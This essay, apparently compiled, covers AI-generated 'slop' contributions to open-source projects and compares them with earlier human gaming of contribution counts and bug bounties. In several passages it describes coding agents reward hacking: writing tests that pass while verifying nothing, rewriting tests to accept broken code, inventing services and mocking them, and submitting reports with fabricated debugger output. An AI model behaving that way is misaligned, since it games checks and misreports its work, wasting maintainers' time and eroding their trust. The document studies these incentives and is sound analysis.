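# AI agents and the appearance of useful contribution in open collaborative projects

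## How contributions are checked and rewarded

Open collaborative projects, such as free software packages and Wikipedia, accept work from people their organisers have never met. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, cites a count in which these casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub but supplied under 2% of the saved changes. Projects have long accommodated them anyway, partly because a few stay and become maintainers, who have the authority to review, accept or refuse changes.

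AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task through many steps and tools, such as editing files and sending the result to a project. Its operator is the person or company that runs it and sets its goal. Many maintainers complain of "AI slop", meaning unwanted, low-value AI-generated submissions. The term doesn't establish why they were submitted. Outsiders mostly reward open work by counting contributions, and an agent can raise a count with very little effort, whether or not the project gains anything. It is harder than the complaints suggest to tell how much of the slop comes from this incentive and how much from models that cannot do better.

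### One pull request, from opening to merging

Suppose a contributor wants to fix a bug in a project on GitHub. Following the steps in GitHub's *About pull requests*, she copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request (PR), a proposal that the project adopt her changes. The PR has its own page with her description, the changed lines and the discussion.

Next, a pull request goes through automated tests and style checks, known as continuous integration (CI). These may not start automatically for a first-time contributor, because in 2021 GitHub began requiring someone with write access to approve the run (GitHub, 2021). GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises that person to read the changes first and watch for edits to the files that control the checks. A maintainer may therefore have to look over a newcomer's request before any tests run.

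Then a person reviews the pull request. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes a common rule that nobody can merge the request, meaning accept its changes into the project, until the checks pass and at least one collaborator approves. Maintainers consider more than whether the code works. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, mention its fit with the project's conventions, design and architecture, as well as the contributor's reputation and responsiveness. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021) also lists the contributor's standing in the project among the decisive factors, and reports that the share of failed builds matters in projects that use CI.

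Busy projects must also decide what to read first, which maintainers call triage. *Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?* (2020) cites a survey of 750 people who integrate outside changes. Their two main difficulties were maintaining quality and choosing among many simultaneous requests. Rahman and colleagues distinguish correctness from what they call reviewability, meaning whether a request brings enough context, evidence and human engagement for a reviewer to spend time on it productively. A correct fix with no stated reason can be harder to handle than an unfinished one whose author explains what is missing.

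Passing automated checks is weaker evidence that a contribution works than it seems. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) points out that generated tests can share the mistaken assumptions of the code they test, and so pass while verifying nothing. A model can also rewrite an existing test so that it accepts broken behaviour, and the reviewer has to notice the change.

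### Who rewards the contributor

The project itself usually pays nothing. The rewards come from elsewhere, and most of the people who give them never read the code.

GitHub has shown a calendar of each user's activity since 2013, when it announced the feature in *Introducing Contributions*. GitHub's *Profile contributions reference* lists "proposing a pull request" among the actions that can count toward the calendar, provided the request goes to an original project and not to someone's copy. The request can count even if nobody merges it, but individual commits (saved changes) must generally reach the project's main branch.

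*A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023) summarises Marlow and Dabbish's interviews with managers and developers who used GitHub in hiring. Interviewees trusted GitHub profiles more than a list of claimed skills, but employers looked only at the traces of activity they could verify quickly. Long commitment to a project is good evidence of ability but takes time to assess. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites work by Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck showing that people increase their visible activity as a job search approaches.

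Other rewards are more direct. Event organisers give prizes for participation, as Hacktoberfest has done for pull requests. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reports of security flaws; the software project curl closed its programme in January 2026, overwhelmed by unfounded AI-generated reports. Token schemes pay contributors in tradable digital tokens according to their recorded activity. An agent may also have been rewarded during training, because developers commonly train coding agents by giving a numerical score to attempts that pass a set of tests and adjusting the model to make such attempts more likely.

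All of these methods use a proxy, a measurable substitute for what someone wants. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing what it was meant to measure. The term comes from AI research, but it also describes a good deal of human behaviour.

### Padding, error and sabotage

Padding is a change or report of little value, made because it will be counted or because it looks like work. In a June 2026 blog post, *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the maintainer Neil (2026) describes a nearly pure case. A contributor who had been almost inactive on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier opened three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. Anthropic's model Claude had made the fixes and signed them off on the contributor's behalf. The changes were "harmless and correct", but Neil closed all three pull requests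 without comment, wondering why anyone would pick these out of all the open problems in the codebase.

Neil thought the contributions were not about the project at all. That is plausible, but it is an inference from their timing and triviality. He says he would like to know whether the prompt asked for issues in general or typos in particular, and concedes that closing the requests may have been unreasonable.

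The case does show that padding need not contain errors. In an honest error, by contrast, someone tries to do something useful and gets it wrong. Lack of skill also produces errors, and more regularly, because the contributor could not have done the job however hard she tried. Sabotage is meant to do harm, but it can look like padding. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit user's warning that some people build up realistic GitHub profiles so that they can later attack the software supply chain, by slipping malicious code into a package that others depend on. A contributor might correct a comma to fill out a CV, to gain the trust needed for an attack, or only to see the comma corrected, and the changed lines would be identical in each case.

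### Three causes of a poor contribution

When the contributor is an agent, a poor result can have three causes: the agent could not do better, training gave it a habit of satisfying checks, or the operator wanted contributions that could be counted. Each cause needs a different remedy, but reviewers can rarely identify the cause from a single pull request. Baltes and colleagues quote a developer who watched an AI invent external services and then write mock versions of them for its code to use. This could have happened because the model could not detect that the services did not exist, or because it had learned in training that code that looks like it works earns a score.

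Experiments can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If the agent fails because it lacks the ability, it should still fail when an operator plainly asks for useful work and supplies the background it needs, and a stronger model should do better under the same instructions. The agent's mistakes should appear both in the parts that the checks cover and in the parts they miss.

A trained habit makes quality more uneven, because the agent can do the work but does it less well in the parts that no check covers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proposes estimating the strength of the habit by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The comparison would miss an agent that has absorbed the habit thoroughly, because it would pad its work in both conditions and the difference would be zero. Comparing two versions of one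 model, trained against different checks, would catch that case, though usually only the developer can run such a test.

To test whether the operator's motive matters, a researcher can vary the instruction. If the same agent sends typo fixes when told to get ten pull requests merged, but a real repair when told to fix what users complain about, the instruction explains the difference. Outside the laboratory, the best evidence is the prompt. Baltes and colleagues want tool developers to automatically link pull requests to session logs, which record prompts and generated changes. Without a log, an observer has only circumstantial signs, such as a burst of small pull requests to unrelated projects or silence when a reviewer asks a question. The operator's motive and the agent's habits can also combine, since an operator who wants volume may use an agent that already tends to send small pull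 requests.

### When submitting pays

A short calculation shows why cheap production changes who submits. Let R be the reward for a contribution that passes the check, c the cost of preparing it, p the chance of passing, and d a deposit that the contributor loses on refusal. The average gain from one submission is

pR − (1 − p)d − c.

The gain is positive when

p > (c + d) / (R + d).

Take a reward of $500. These figures, like all the numbers in the table and in the calculations below, are illustrative.

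| Cost of preparing (c) | Deposit (d) | Submitting pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | none | 60% |
| $1 | none | 0.2% |
| $1 | $50 | about 9% |
| $300 | $50 | about 64% |

When a successful fix earns $500, someone who spends $300 worth of time on it needs to be fairly confident in it. An agent that costs $1 per try breaks even if one try in 500 succeeds. If one in a hundred succeeds, its operator makes an average of $4 per submission. A thousand submissions then make $4,000 and leave the project with 990 requests to refuse. Afroz and colleagues similarly say that the effort of producing something plausible used to limit the number of submissions, and that AI tools have weakened this limit.

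The deposit raises the break-even success rate more than fortyfold for the $1 contributor but barely changes it for the careful one. At a 1% success rate, the operator in the example would now lose an average of $45.50 per attempt. The formula assumes that contributors can estimate p and don't mind risk, but a newcomer may well mind losing $50. Real deposits and quotas bring other complications, and d could be an account's standing instead of money.

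The condition depends only on p, the chance that a submission passes the check, and not on the contribution's value. For a square on the GitHub calendar, the check is little more than opening the request, so p is close to one. Neil's three typo fixes would presumably have passed any automated test, but a maintainer's judgement stopped them. A deposit therefore deters submissions that are likely to fail, but not useless ones that are likely enough to pass. Padding that passes 40% of the time is still worth submitting when the threshold is 9%.

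### What reaches the reviewer

Suppose a project's checks pass 95% of useful work and 40% of padding. If half of 1,000 pull requests are useful, 475 useful ones and 200 padded ones pass, so about 70% of what passes is useful. If only 10% are useful, the same checks pass 95 useful requests and 360 padded ones, and the useful share of what passes drops to about 21%. To get back to 70%, the project would have to cut the pass rate for padding from 40% to about 4%.

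Reviewers' workload also grows if padded requests add to the useful ones rather than replace them. With 500 useful requests and 4,500 padded ones, 2,275 pass the checks, up from 675, so reviewers read more than three times as many requests to find the same 475 useful ones.

Reviewers can fall back on other signals, but some of these are less reliable when text is easy to produce. For example, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job posts, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers turned to work histories instead. In open source, work histories are open to the same abuse, because people who pad their contributions are trying to build a history of merged changes.

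Reviewers say they have adjusted how they judge AI-written pull requests. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written requests, 55% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 29% for human-written ones, and they relied less on test coverage. The share who would block approval while doubts remained was also higher for AI-written requests, at 44% compared with 19%. Doing more of the reasoning themselves takes reviewers more time per request, when there are also more requests to review.

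These are reports of what people think they do. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers judged revisions labeled as human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, with developers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that carries over to whole pull requests, a complicated bad change is more likely to be accepted than a simple bad one.

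### Paying for the part that can be measured

In economics, Goodhart's law holds that once a proxy becomes a goal in itself, it is no longer a useful measure (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*). The law doesn't explain how this happens, and it makes every measure seem equally likely to fail. Two models describe a mechanism and allow for differences between measures.

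Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore drills what the test covers instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Their formal result concerns a home remodelling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work is finished on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. If attention to timeliness takes attention from these other qualities, and the job is worthless without some of them, then any bonus for timeliness leads the contractor to attend only to timeliness, and the homeowner gets nothing of value. A fixed wage does better, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

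The proof also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and do not much care how they divide it. A volunteer who likes the project fits this assumption well, so paying her for each merged pull request could be worse than paying her nothing. An operator who wants only the money does not fit it and would send nothing without the payment. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that the case for rewarding the measured part of a job is stronger when doing that part makes the unmeasured part easier.

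Wang and Huang apply the model to trained agents. They assume that an agent acts as if the value of each quality of its output were a weighted average of the value the designer places on it and the value the evaluation gives it, where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the evaluation. Suppose a designer values passing tests and readable code at 1 each, but the evaluation values tests at 1 and ignores readability. If λ is one half, the agent acts as though tests were worth 1 and readability only 0.5, so it puts too little effort into readability. Wang and Huang prove that some distortion of this kind occurs whenever an evaluation omits a quality that matters, and conclude that reward hacking is a structural result rather than a fixable bug. This conclusion depends on their assumption that λ is above zero. λ would have to be measured for a given agent to determine whether the distortion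 is large enough to matter.

Kleinberg and Raghavan study when a score can bring out real effort. In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. A student can study, which raises both, or cheat on the test or copy the homework, each of which raises only one. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 units to each score, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 units to one. Cheating and copying each raise a single score faster than studying does. But matching an hour of study on both scores takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when the shortcuts take longer than studying, the teacher can always weight the two scores so that the student does best by spending all their time studying.

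The result reverses if the shortcuts save enough time. If an hour of cheating or copying adds 5 units, the student can replace an hour of study with 48 minutes of cheating and copying combined. No weighting will then induce her to study, and neither will any other rule under which higher scores never leave her worse off. Contribution scores face roughly the same problem when plausible code becomes easier to produce.

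Adding measures can help, but only if each has to be faked separately. Suppose a project adds a third score, and an hour of study raises each score by 2 while an hour on a separate shortcut raises one score by 5. Matching an hour of study on all three scores then takes 72 minutes of shortcuts, so studying is again faster. An agent, however, can write the code, the tests and a polished description from one prompt. If one shortcut raises every score by 5 an hour, it matches an hour of study in 24 minutes, however many scores there are. The project therefore needs a measure that rises with useful work and can't be raised just by generating more output.

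The model makes two strong assumptions, that the evaluator knows how effort turns into scores and that the person scored always finds the best response. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by allowing for people who do not fully understand the rule. It also replaces the running score with a pass or fail result, which is closer to a merge decision.

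### Reviewer time as a commons

In these models, the person who sets the reward also suffers from the bad work. In open source, these are often different people. An employer who counts merged pull requests leaves the reviewing to volunteer maintainers, who had no say in what the employer counts.

Baltes and colleagues describe the outcome as a tragedy of the commons. In Garrett Hardin's example, each herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the whole gain but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone, so the herd grows until the pasture fails. Here the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise. Contributors who submit unchecked AI output save hours and raise their contribution count, but leave the checking to someone else. Economists call this kind of burden on others an externality. One team in their material reported 30 pull requests a day among six reviewers.

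That material consists of 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News threads in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". The posts are good evidence of what annoys people, but they can't reliably show how common the annoyance is. The argument itself needs less support, since it follows from contributions being quick to generate and slow to review, with different people doing the generating and the reviewing. It applies even when the contributions are valid. People using the same AI tools reported the same real bugs to the Linux kernel's security list, until Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Baltes and colleagues expect better models to reduce the effort per contribution, but as long as a human must check some part of each one, total review time still rises with the number submitted.

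Unlike the herders on Hardin's pasture, maintainers can keep outsiders out, as Neil did, or close a request unread in seconds, but they then lose useful contributions from strangers. Hardin's herders also had no rules, whereas Baltes and colleagues draw on Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that sustained shared resources for long periods by making and enforcing their own. Most of the rules the researchers propose would require contributors to show how they checked their work before a reviewer starts, which would move some of the work back to the person who submits.

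## How people have gamed contribution counts

People padded their contributions long before AI agents could do it for them. These older cases are useful for comparison because some organisers published their exact rules for rewards and then changed them on a known date.

### Four pull requests for a T-shirt

The best-documented case is Hacktoberfest, an event that the cloud company DigitalOcean has run every October since 2014 to bring people into open source. DigitalOcean asked the first participants to make 50 commits, and 505 of the 676 people who signed up did so. By 2020 the requirement had fallen to four valid pull requests, and DigitalOcean (2020) offered a T-shirt or a planted tree to those who met it.

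Hacktoberfest counted a pull request to any public GitHub project unless a maintainer objected, even if nobody merged or approved it. *Spamtoberfest* (2020) quotes the event's instructions, which told maintainers to label unwanted requests "invalid" or "spam" and close them. The easiest way to qualify was therefore a small edit that required no knowledge of the code, often to the README, the file that introduces a project to visitors. One participant added the heading "Great Work" to the README of the HTML standard.

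That year a YouTube video showing how to make such edits became popular. According to *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, a retrospective based on an interview with the event's organiser Phoebe Quincy, thousands of people learned the method. Many added a useless comment to a line of code or "corrected" punctuation that was already right.

Domenic Denicola, one of the HTML standard's maintainers, described the result on his blog, domenic.me. Before October had begun in his time zone, spam pull requests were arriving at about four an hour. For each one, a maintainer had to open the page, judge the change, close the request, label it, lock the discussion and report the sender to GitHub. He and his colleagues had closed 11 that day, and each request had triggered a notification to the 485 people who follow the project, or more than 5,000 notifications in all. Labelling a request as spam invalidated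 only that attempt, so the sender could keep trying other projects until a maintainer failed to apply the label within the seven days allowed.

GitHub told one complainant that its staff did not enforce the event's rules. It pointed maintainers to a setting that temporarily blocks people new to a project, but this also blocks newcomers who would contribute something useful.

DigitalOcean changed the rules at noon UTC on 3 October. From then on, a pull request counted if the project had opted in by adding the topic "hacktoberfest" and a maintainer had merged the request, approved it or labelled it as accepted. In projects that had not opted in, a request counted only if a maintainer labelled it as accepted. Requests that had already qualified still counted.

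The important difference is that the old rule counted requests that maintainers ignored. If half of all maintainers refused a trivial request and the other half never got round to it, someone who sent eight could expect four to count under the old rule. Under the new rule none would count, however many the person sent. The new rule also disadvantages honest newcomers, since a good pull request that nobody reads doesn't count either.

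### Hacktoberfest's spam figures

The number of spam labels is a poor guide to the amount of spam. Maintainers labelled 1,861 pull requests invalid in 2017 (0.8%) and 11,083 in 2018 (2.7%). For 2019, Denicola cites 3,712 labelled as spam. In its summary of the 2020 event, DigitalOcean reported that 9,598 of 621,104 were labelled as spam or invalid, or only 1.5%. Yet it also reported that the volume of poor contributions between 30 September and 3 October surpassed anything it or GitHub had seen before.

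Labelling takes work, and after 3 October most maintainers had little reason to do it because unwanted requests no longer counted. The meaning of the labels also changed from year to year. There could therefore have been a lot of spam in 2020 even if the count was low.

The figures for qualifying requests are more informative. In about three days under the old rule, 114,944 pull requests qualified (about 38,000 a day). Over the remaining four weeks, maintainers merged, approved or labelled as accepted another 269,331 (about 9,500 a day). Some of this fourfold drop would have happened anyway, since participation peaks when the event opens, and some of the requests that stopped qualifying were probably good. But the drop gives a rough idea of how many requests had counted only because nobody had objected.

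Many maintainers still opted in to the event. The number of projects with the "hacktoberfest" topic rose from about 2,000 on 3 October to about 63,000 by the end of the month. Participants also sent 172,599 requests to projects that had not opted in. Some of these may have been ordinary work, since DigitalOcean's system would have recorded that too once a person had signed up.

Once pull requests needed a maintainer's approval, some participants created their own projects, had friends send requests and approved them. DigitalOcean responded by excluding projects that existed mainly to help people qualify. In a report on a later year's event, Cowley, in *hacktoberfest-data*, notes that far more requests were discounted because they went to excluded projects than because they were labelled as spam. Fake projects do much less harm than trivial requests to real ones, because they use up the organiser's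 T-shirts but don't waste volunteers' time.

The new rules stayed in place, and in 2021 DigitalOcean began banning people who repeatedly sent spam. Participation fell from 169,886 to about 141,000. DigitalOcean's *Hacktoberfest 2021 recap* (2021) reports that maintainers had less spam and were happier, but it cites their comments rather than a count. The company later replaced the T-shirt with a digital badge. Cowley writes that participation was then much lower than in earlier years, and thinks this was probably because of the change in reward. The T-shirt had evidently attracted many people, but the drop doesn't show how many of them had been sending useful work.

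### A tutorial and a company target

Some mass padding of contribution counts comes from people who hardly know what they are doing. *Express.js Spam PRs Incident Highlights the Commoditization of Open Source Contributions* (Gooding, 2024) describes how viewers of a beginner's GitHub course on the YouTube channel Apna College sent hundreds of meaningless pull requests to Express.js, a popular web framework. The course had demonstrated a pull request on Express.js instead of on a practice project, and viewers copied the steps. The channel later pinned a comment telling students to practise in their own projects.

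Gooding connects the incident to the advice that beginners should contribute to open source to get their first job. That advice probably explains why many people were watching, but some viewers may just have been doing the exercise as shown. The video had 1.4 million views, so even 1,000 requests would have come from fewer than one view in a thousand. A project can receive more requests than it can handle even when almost everyone who sees the instructions leaves it alone. Some onlookers also wrongly directed their anger at the students who had opened the requests, and harassed them.

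In June 2021, Qu Wenruo, who works on the Linux kernel's btrfs file system, accused staff at the Chinese company Huawei of sending patches to meet targets. He had noticed a patch from a Huawei developer that removed an error message from a test, then searched and found more of the same kind, along with some spelling fixes. Qu (2021) titled his message to the developer, sent on the kernel's mailing list, *Please don't waste maintainers' time on your KPI grabbing patches*. KPI stands for key performance indicator, a number that an employer uses to judge work.

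Qu's accusation went beyond the evidence. He had inferred that a target existed from an email address and a pattern of small patches, and he gave no count of the patches or the time maintainers had spent on them. In reply, Leizhen (2021) listed earlier work on improving a hardware driver's performance and said the cleanups were something to do when time allowed. Leizhen neither confirmed nor denied that there was a target.

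Qu accepted that the earlier work was solid, and his second message was more constructive. He asked the developer to send small fixes together, with a cover letter explaining them, so that each maintainer would not have to work out the purpose of every patch separately. He also suggested better uses of the developer's time, such as automated testing of maintainers' versions of the kernel and replacing code that deliberately crashes the system when it meets an error. He objected partly because a capable developer was doing work a beginner could have done.

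### Tokens for empty packages

People padded their contributions on a much larger scale when money was involved. The tea protocol, or tea.xyz, is a scheme to pay open-source developers in a cryptocurrency. A project's owner registers it by adding a file named tea.yaml, which lists the digital wallets of the people responsible for the project. After a test version opened in February 2024, strangers began sending pull requests to add this file to projects they had never worked on. By 6 March there were 565 of these requests, according to *New tea.xyz Crypto Spam Targets Open Source Projects on GitHub* (Gooding, 2024). One sender told a maintainer that uploading the file was part of a job and that he did not know what it was for.

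Max Howell, the head of tea, apologised and promised to check that people were genuine contributors before generating the file for them. This would stop people from claiming someone else's project, but not from registering worthless projects of their own.

The reward gave people a reason to publish worthless projects. Tea ranks a package mainly by its dependents, the other packages that need it to run. In principle this is a sensible proxy for usefulness, because developers usually build on code they find useful. But anyone can publish to npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, so a spammer can register one package and then publish thousands more that name it as a dependency.

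The security company Phylum traced this activity in *Digital Detritus*. It found a script that published packages under random names while switching between npm credentials. One registered package, far-web3-neck, had 7,721 dependents. Npm normally received 500 to 1,000 new packages a day, but more than seven times that at the peak in early March 2024. People were collecting test tokens, which had no value at the time, in the hope of exchanging them for something later.

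Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2025), in *Spilling the Tea*, measured the effect across npm, using a March 2025 copy of the registry with nearly 3.9 million packages. They found 50,953 packages that had registered for tokens and another 484,595 that depended on them directly or indirectly. They classed a package as likely spam if it dated from 2024 or later, had no more than 350 downloads a week, and either contained the tea file or depended on other spam. The download limit is npm's estimate of how many downloads automated programs alone can produce. They then repeated the test on other packages by the same publishers, in case some had hidden their connections.

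Wyss and colleagues estimate that up to 207,101 packages were spam, including 98.6% of those registered for tokens. About 94% of the spam was still on npm. The total must include some honest packages, because a new package that a beginner registered and nobody downloaded would meet all three conditions. But removing the suspected spam from the data almost eliminates the abnormal spike in new packages in early 2024, so the estimate is unlikely to be far off. Wyss and colleagues also say they cannot establish intent in every case, since some people may have been testing the system's defences.

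Tea's defences include monitoring for sudden growth in a package's dependents, but Wyss and colleagues point out that a patient spammer could release packages slowly enough to look like natural growth. TechRadar's *Amazon researchers uncover major token farming malware scam* reports that in November 2025 Amazon's researchers flagged more than 150,000 packages linked to the scheme. In *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, Burckhardt (2025) identifies that wave as activity his company had tracked for nearly two years. The spam also reduces honest participants' share of the tokens.

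### Streaks, points and profiles

People also pad their work for rewards with no cash value. Until May 2016, GitHub profiles showed each user's current and longest streaks of daily contributions. GitHub then removed both counters without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) used the change as a natural experiment, comparing the activity of 433,138 developers before and after it.

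Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in early 2016 exceeded 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017. The share of work done at weekends fell from 21.9% to 21.8%, and by a little more among people with long streaks. When Moldon and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in other weeks, they found no earlier date with as large a drop in weekend work.

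The best evidence of padding is how often developers made exactly one contribution in a day, the minimum needed to continue a streak. In streaks of 60 days or more, they did this on 36% of days in the year before GitHub removed the streak counter and on 32% in the year after. Moldon and colleagues doubt that contributions made to preserve a streak were very useful, but they did not measure quality. Even if the counter caused the whole difference, it would explain only about one in nine of the earlier single-contribution days. Most people apparently had some other reason for contributing only once in a day, although GitHub kept the activity calendar, which may still encourage some padding.

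The sample leaves out developers whose location the researchers could not determine, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause. The response also varied by country. Developers in China continued their streaks at about the same rate, while those in Western countries cut back.

Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow earn reputation points that give them extra powers, eventually including many of the tools that moderators have. For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021) read 1,697 posts from discussions about the site's rules and identified six schemes for gaming reputation. In one, called a voting ring, friends vote for one another's posts. In another, users seek an easy badge by answering very unpopular questions and collecting votes. In a third, users make small, meaningless edits to other people's posts, because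 an accepted edit earns two points.

A user loses two points for each refused edit, a penalty that works like the deposit in the earlier calculation. Since preparing an edit takes almost no effort, submitting one is worthwhile when its chance of acceptance exceeds 50%. The harmless wording changes that users complained about would probably be accepted more often than that.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that voting rings were the most common scheme on Stack Overflow, but they had collected the posts by searching for the words "voting ring", so this ranking means little. Their programs for detecting gaming are more informative. One flagged isolated groups whose members kept answering one another, and another flagged users whose reputation jumped suddenly. Stack Overflow had removed points from around 60–80% of the flagged users. This suggests that the programs were often right, but it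 doesn't show how many cheats they missed, or whether the rest of the flagged users were innocent or Stack Overflow had failed to catch them.

Some users have found ways to improve a profile without contributing anything. In June 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, warned maintainers about accounts that were approving pull requests more than a year after the projects closed or merged them. Gooding (2024) explains in *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* that the user's activity feed then shows an approval of a merged change in a well-known project. People who noticed the practice asked GitHub to stop counting such approvals. OpenSSF was concerned that the accounts might be building trust for an attack, but it had not seen the practice lead directly to one.

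### What newcomers gain from being counted

Counts and prizes also bring in people who do useful work. MongoDB's *5 Key Takeaways from Hacktoberfest 2020* describes more than 100 contributions from over 50 people to one of the company's projects, in the same month that other maintainers complained of spam. In *Hacktoberfest 2020*, Peter (2020) describes enjoying the event in earlier years as both a contributor and a maintainer, and choosing to opt in. Several participants told DigitalOcean in 2018 that the previous year's event had led them to make their first contribution and that they had kept contributing since.

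*In Defence of Hacktoberfest* (2020) argues that many people drawn in by the reward will probably keep contributing. This is the strongest argument for such events, but it has the least evidence. DigitalOcean selected its success stories, and none of these accounts compares how long Hacktoberfest's newcomers stay with how long others do.

Qu's history supports the argument better than the organisers' stories do, since he had no event to promote. He told the Huawei developer that he had started in the kernel with this kind of cleanup, and that he welcomed it from students and first-time contributors because some of them might stay. A maintainer who reviews a beginner's spelling fix gives a few minutes to someone who may later fix something important. The maintainer gets much less in return for reviewing the same fix from an agent, because the review trains nobody unless the agent's operator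 is paying attention and wants to learn.

A target can also help people who are trying to form a habit. Moldon and colleagues looked at about 1,600 developers who had chosen to take on a challenge to code for 100 days in a row and had copied a template for it. Many gave up when the streak counter disappeared, but others reached 100 days without it. A large number of those had been working toward the 100-day target and stopped before day 105.

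### Comparing these cases with agents

| Case | What counted | Cheap way to produce it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktoberfest, before 3 October 2020 | Four pull requests | Edit a README | No maintainer objects |
| Express.js | A visible contribution | Copy the tutorial's steps | None |
| Linux kernel | Patches, if Qu was right | Remove a message or fix spelling | Maintainer's review |
| tea.xyz packages | Dependents | Publish empty packages with a script | Automated ranking |
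| GitHub streaks | Days in a row | One contribution a day | Automatic count |
| Stack Overflow edits | Accepted edits | Change a few words | Approval of the edit |
| Old pull requests | Approvals on a profile | Approve a request merged long ago | None |

In most of these cases, the contributor could earn the reward without persuading anyone who needed the work that it was useful. Either nobody checked, the check was automatic, or the contributor could choose a friend to do it. The kernel patches are the main exception. Maintainers could refuse them, but Qu objected to the time that refusing and arguing took.

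Most of the people involved copied the shortcut from a video or ran someone else's script, which is why small tricks became large problems within days. An operator can give an agent a method even more easily, by putting it in a prompt.

The padding also has recognisable features: the changes are about as small as the rules allow, similar ones appear in many unrelated projects, and they have little to do with the problems users have reported. An agent's contributions might show the same features, but so do an honest beginner's, and the students who flooded Express.js may not have been trying to raise a contribution count.

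The streak study has better evidence because the reward changed while the developers and their tools stayed largely the same. An experiment on agents could likewise change what earns credit while keeping the model and the available tasks the same.

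## Bug bounties and reports that only look like vulnerabilities

A bug bounty can pay far more than a T-shirt or a few reputation points, and a reporter can claim it with a written description instead of working code. The fullest public record of a bounty comes from curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations. He has written regularly about the bounty and what happened after it closed.

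### From report to payment

Someone who thinks she has found a security flaw, or vulnerability, writes a report explaining how an attacker could use it. She usually sends it privately, through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that handles reports for many organisations, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before users have a fix. A good report includes a reproducer, a short program that triggers the problem.

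The project's security team checks whether the problem exists and whether an attacker could use it to do harm. Many reports fail the second check because the software misbehaves harmlessly or in a way its documentation already warns about. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) describes how curl's maintainers sort reports. They treat a harmless fault as an ordinary bug. They rate the severity of a real vulnerability as low, medium, high or critical, then write a fix and publish an advisory with a CVE identifier, the flaw's number in a public catalogue.

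*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM conference, reports that curl offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Reporters lose little by overstating severity, since the team can simply lower the rating. Stenberg said the $10,000 was why "every report is labeled critical". His team could quickly place over 90% of recent years' submissions below high severity, and he considers it almost unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem.

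Some reporters press their case even when no money is at stake. In February 2026, after the bounty had ended, one reporter appealed against curl's refusal to assign a CVE identifier to a bug that appears only with a hostname the internet's naming system doesn't allow. Stenberg had to explain the decision three times to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, before it agreed with him in June. He declined to guess why the identifier mattered so much. A published flaw can strengthen a CV, much as a merged pull request can.

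### The cost of disproving a report

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that every report to curl occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

The time a team spends disproving reports for each real flaw it confirms depends heavily on the share of reports that are genuine. If 15% are genuine, the team disproves between five and six reports per confirmed flaw, which takes about 8.5 hours even if each report takes only an hour and a half. At 5%, it disproves 19, which takes 28.5 hours.

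A reporter only has to describe a plausible way for the code to fail, but the team has to work out whether the code can behave that way. In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" to curl involving HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages, and included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience that he had wasted far too much time on it. Looking up the function would have settled the matter quickly, but debugger output had previously been fairly good evidence that somebody had run the code.

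Neil could close three typo fixes without comment and lose very little, but a security team that ignores a report risks leaving a real vulnerability for attackers to exploit.

### Invalid reports before AI

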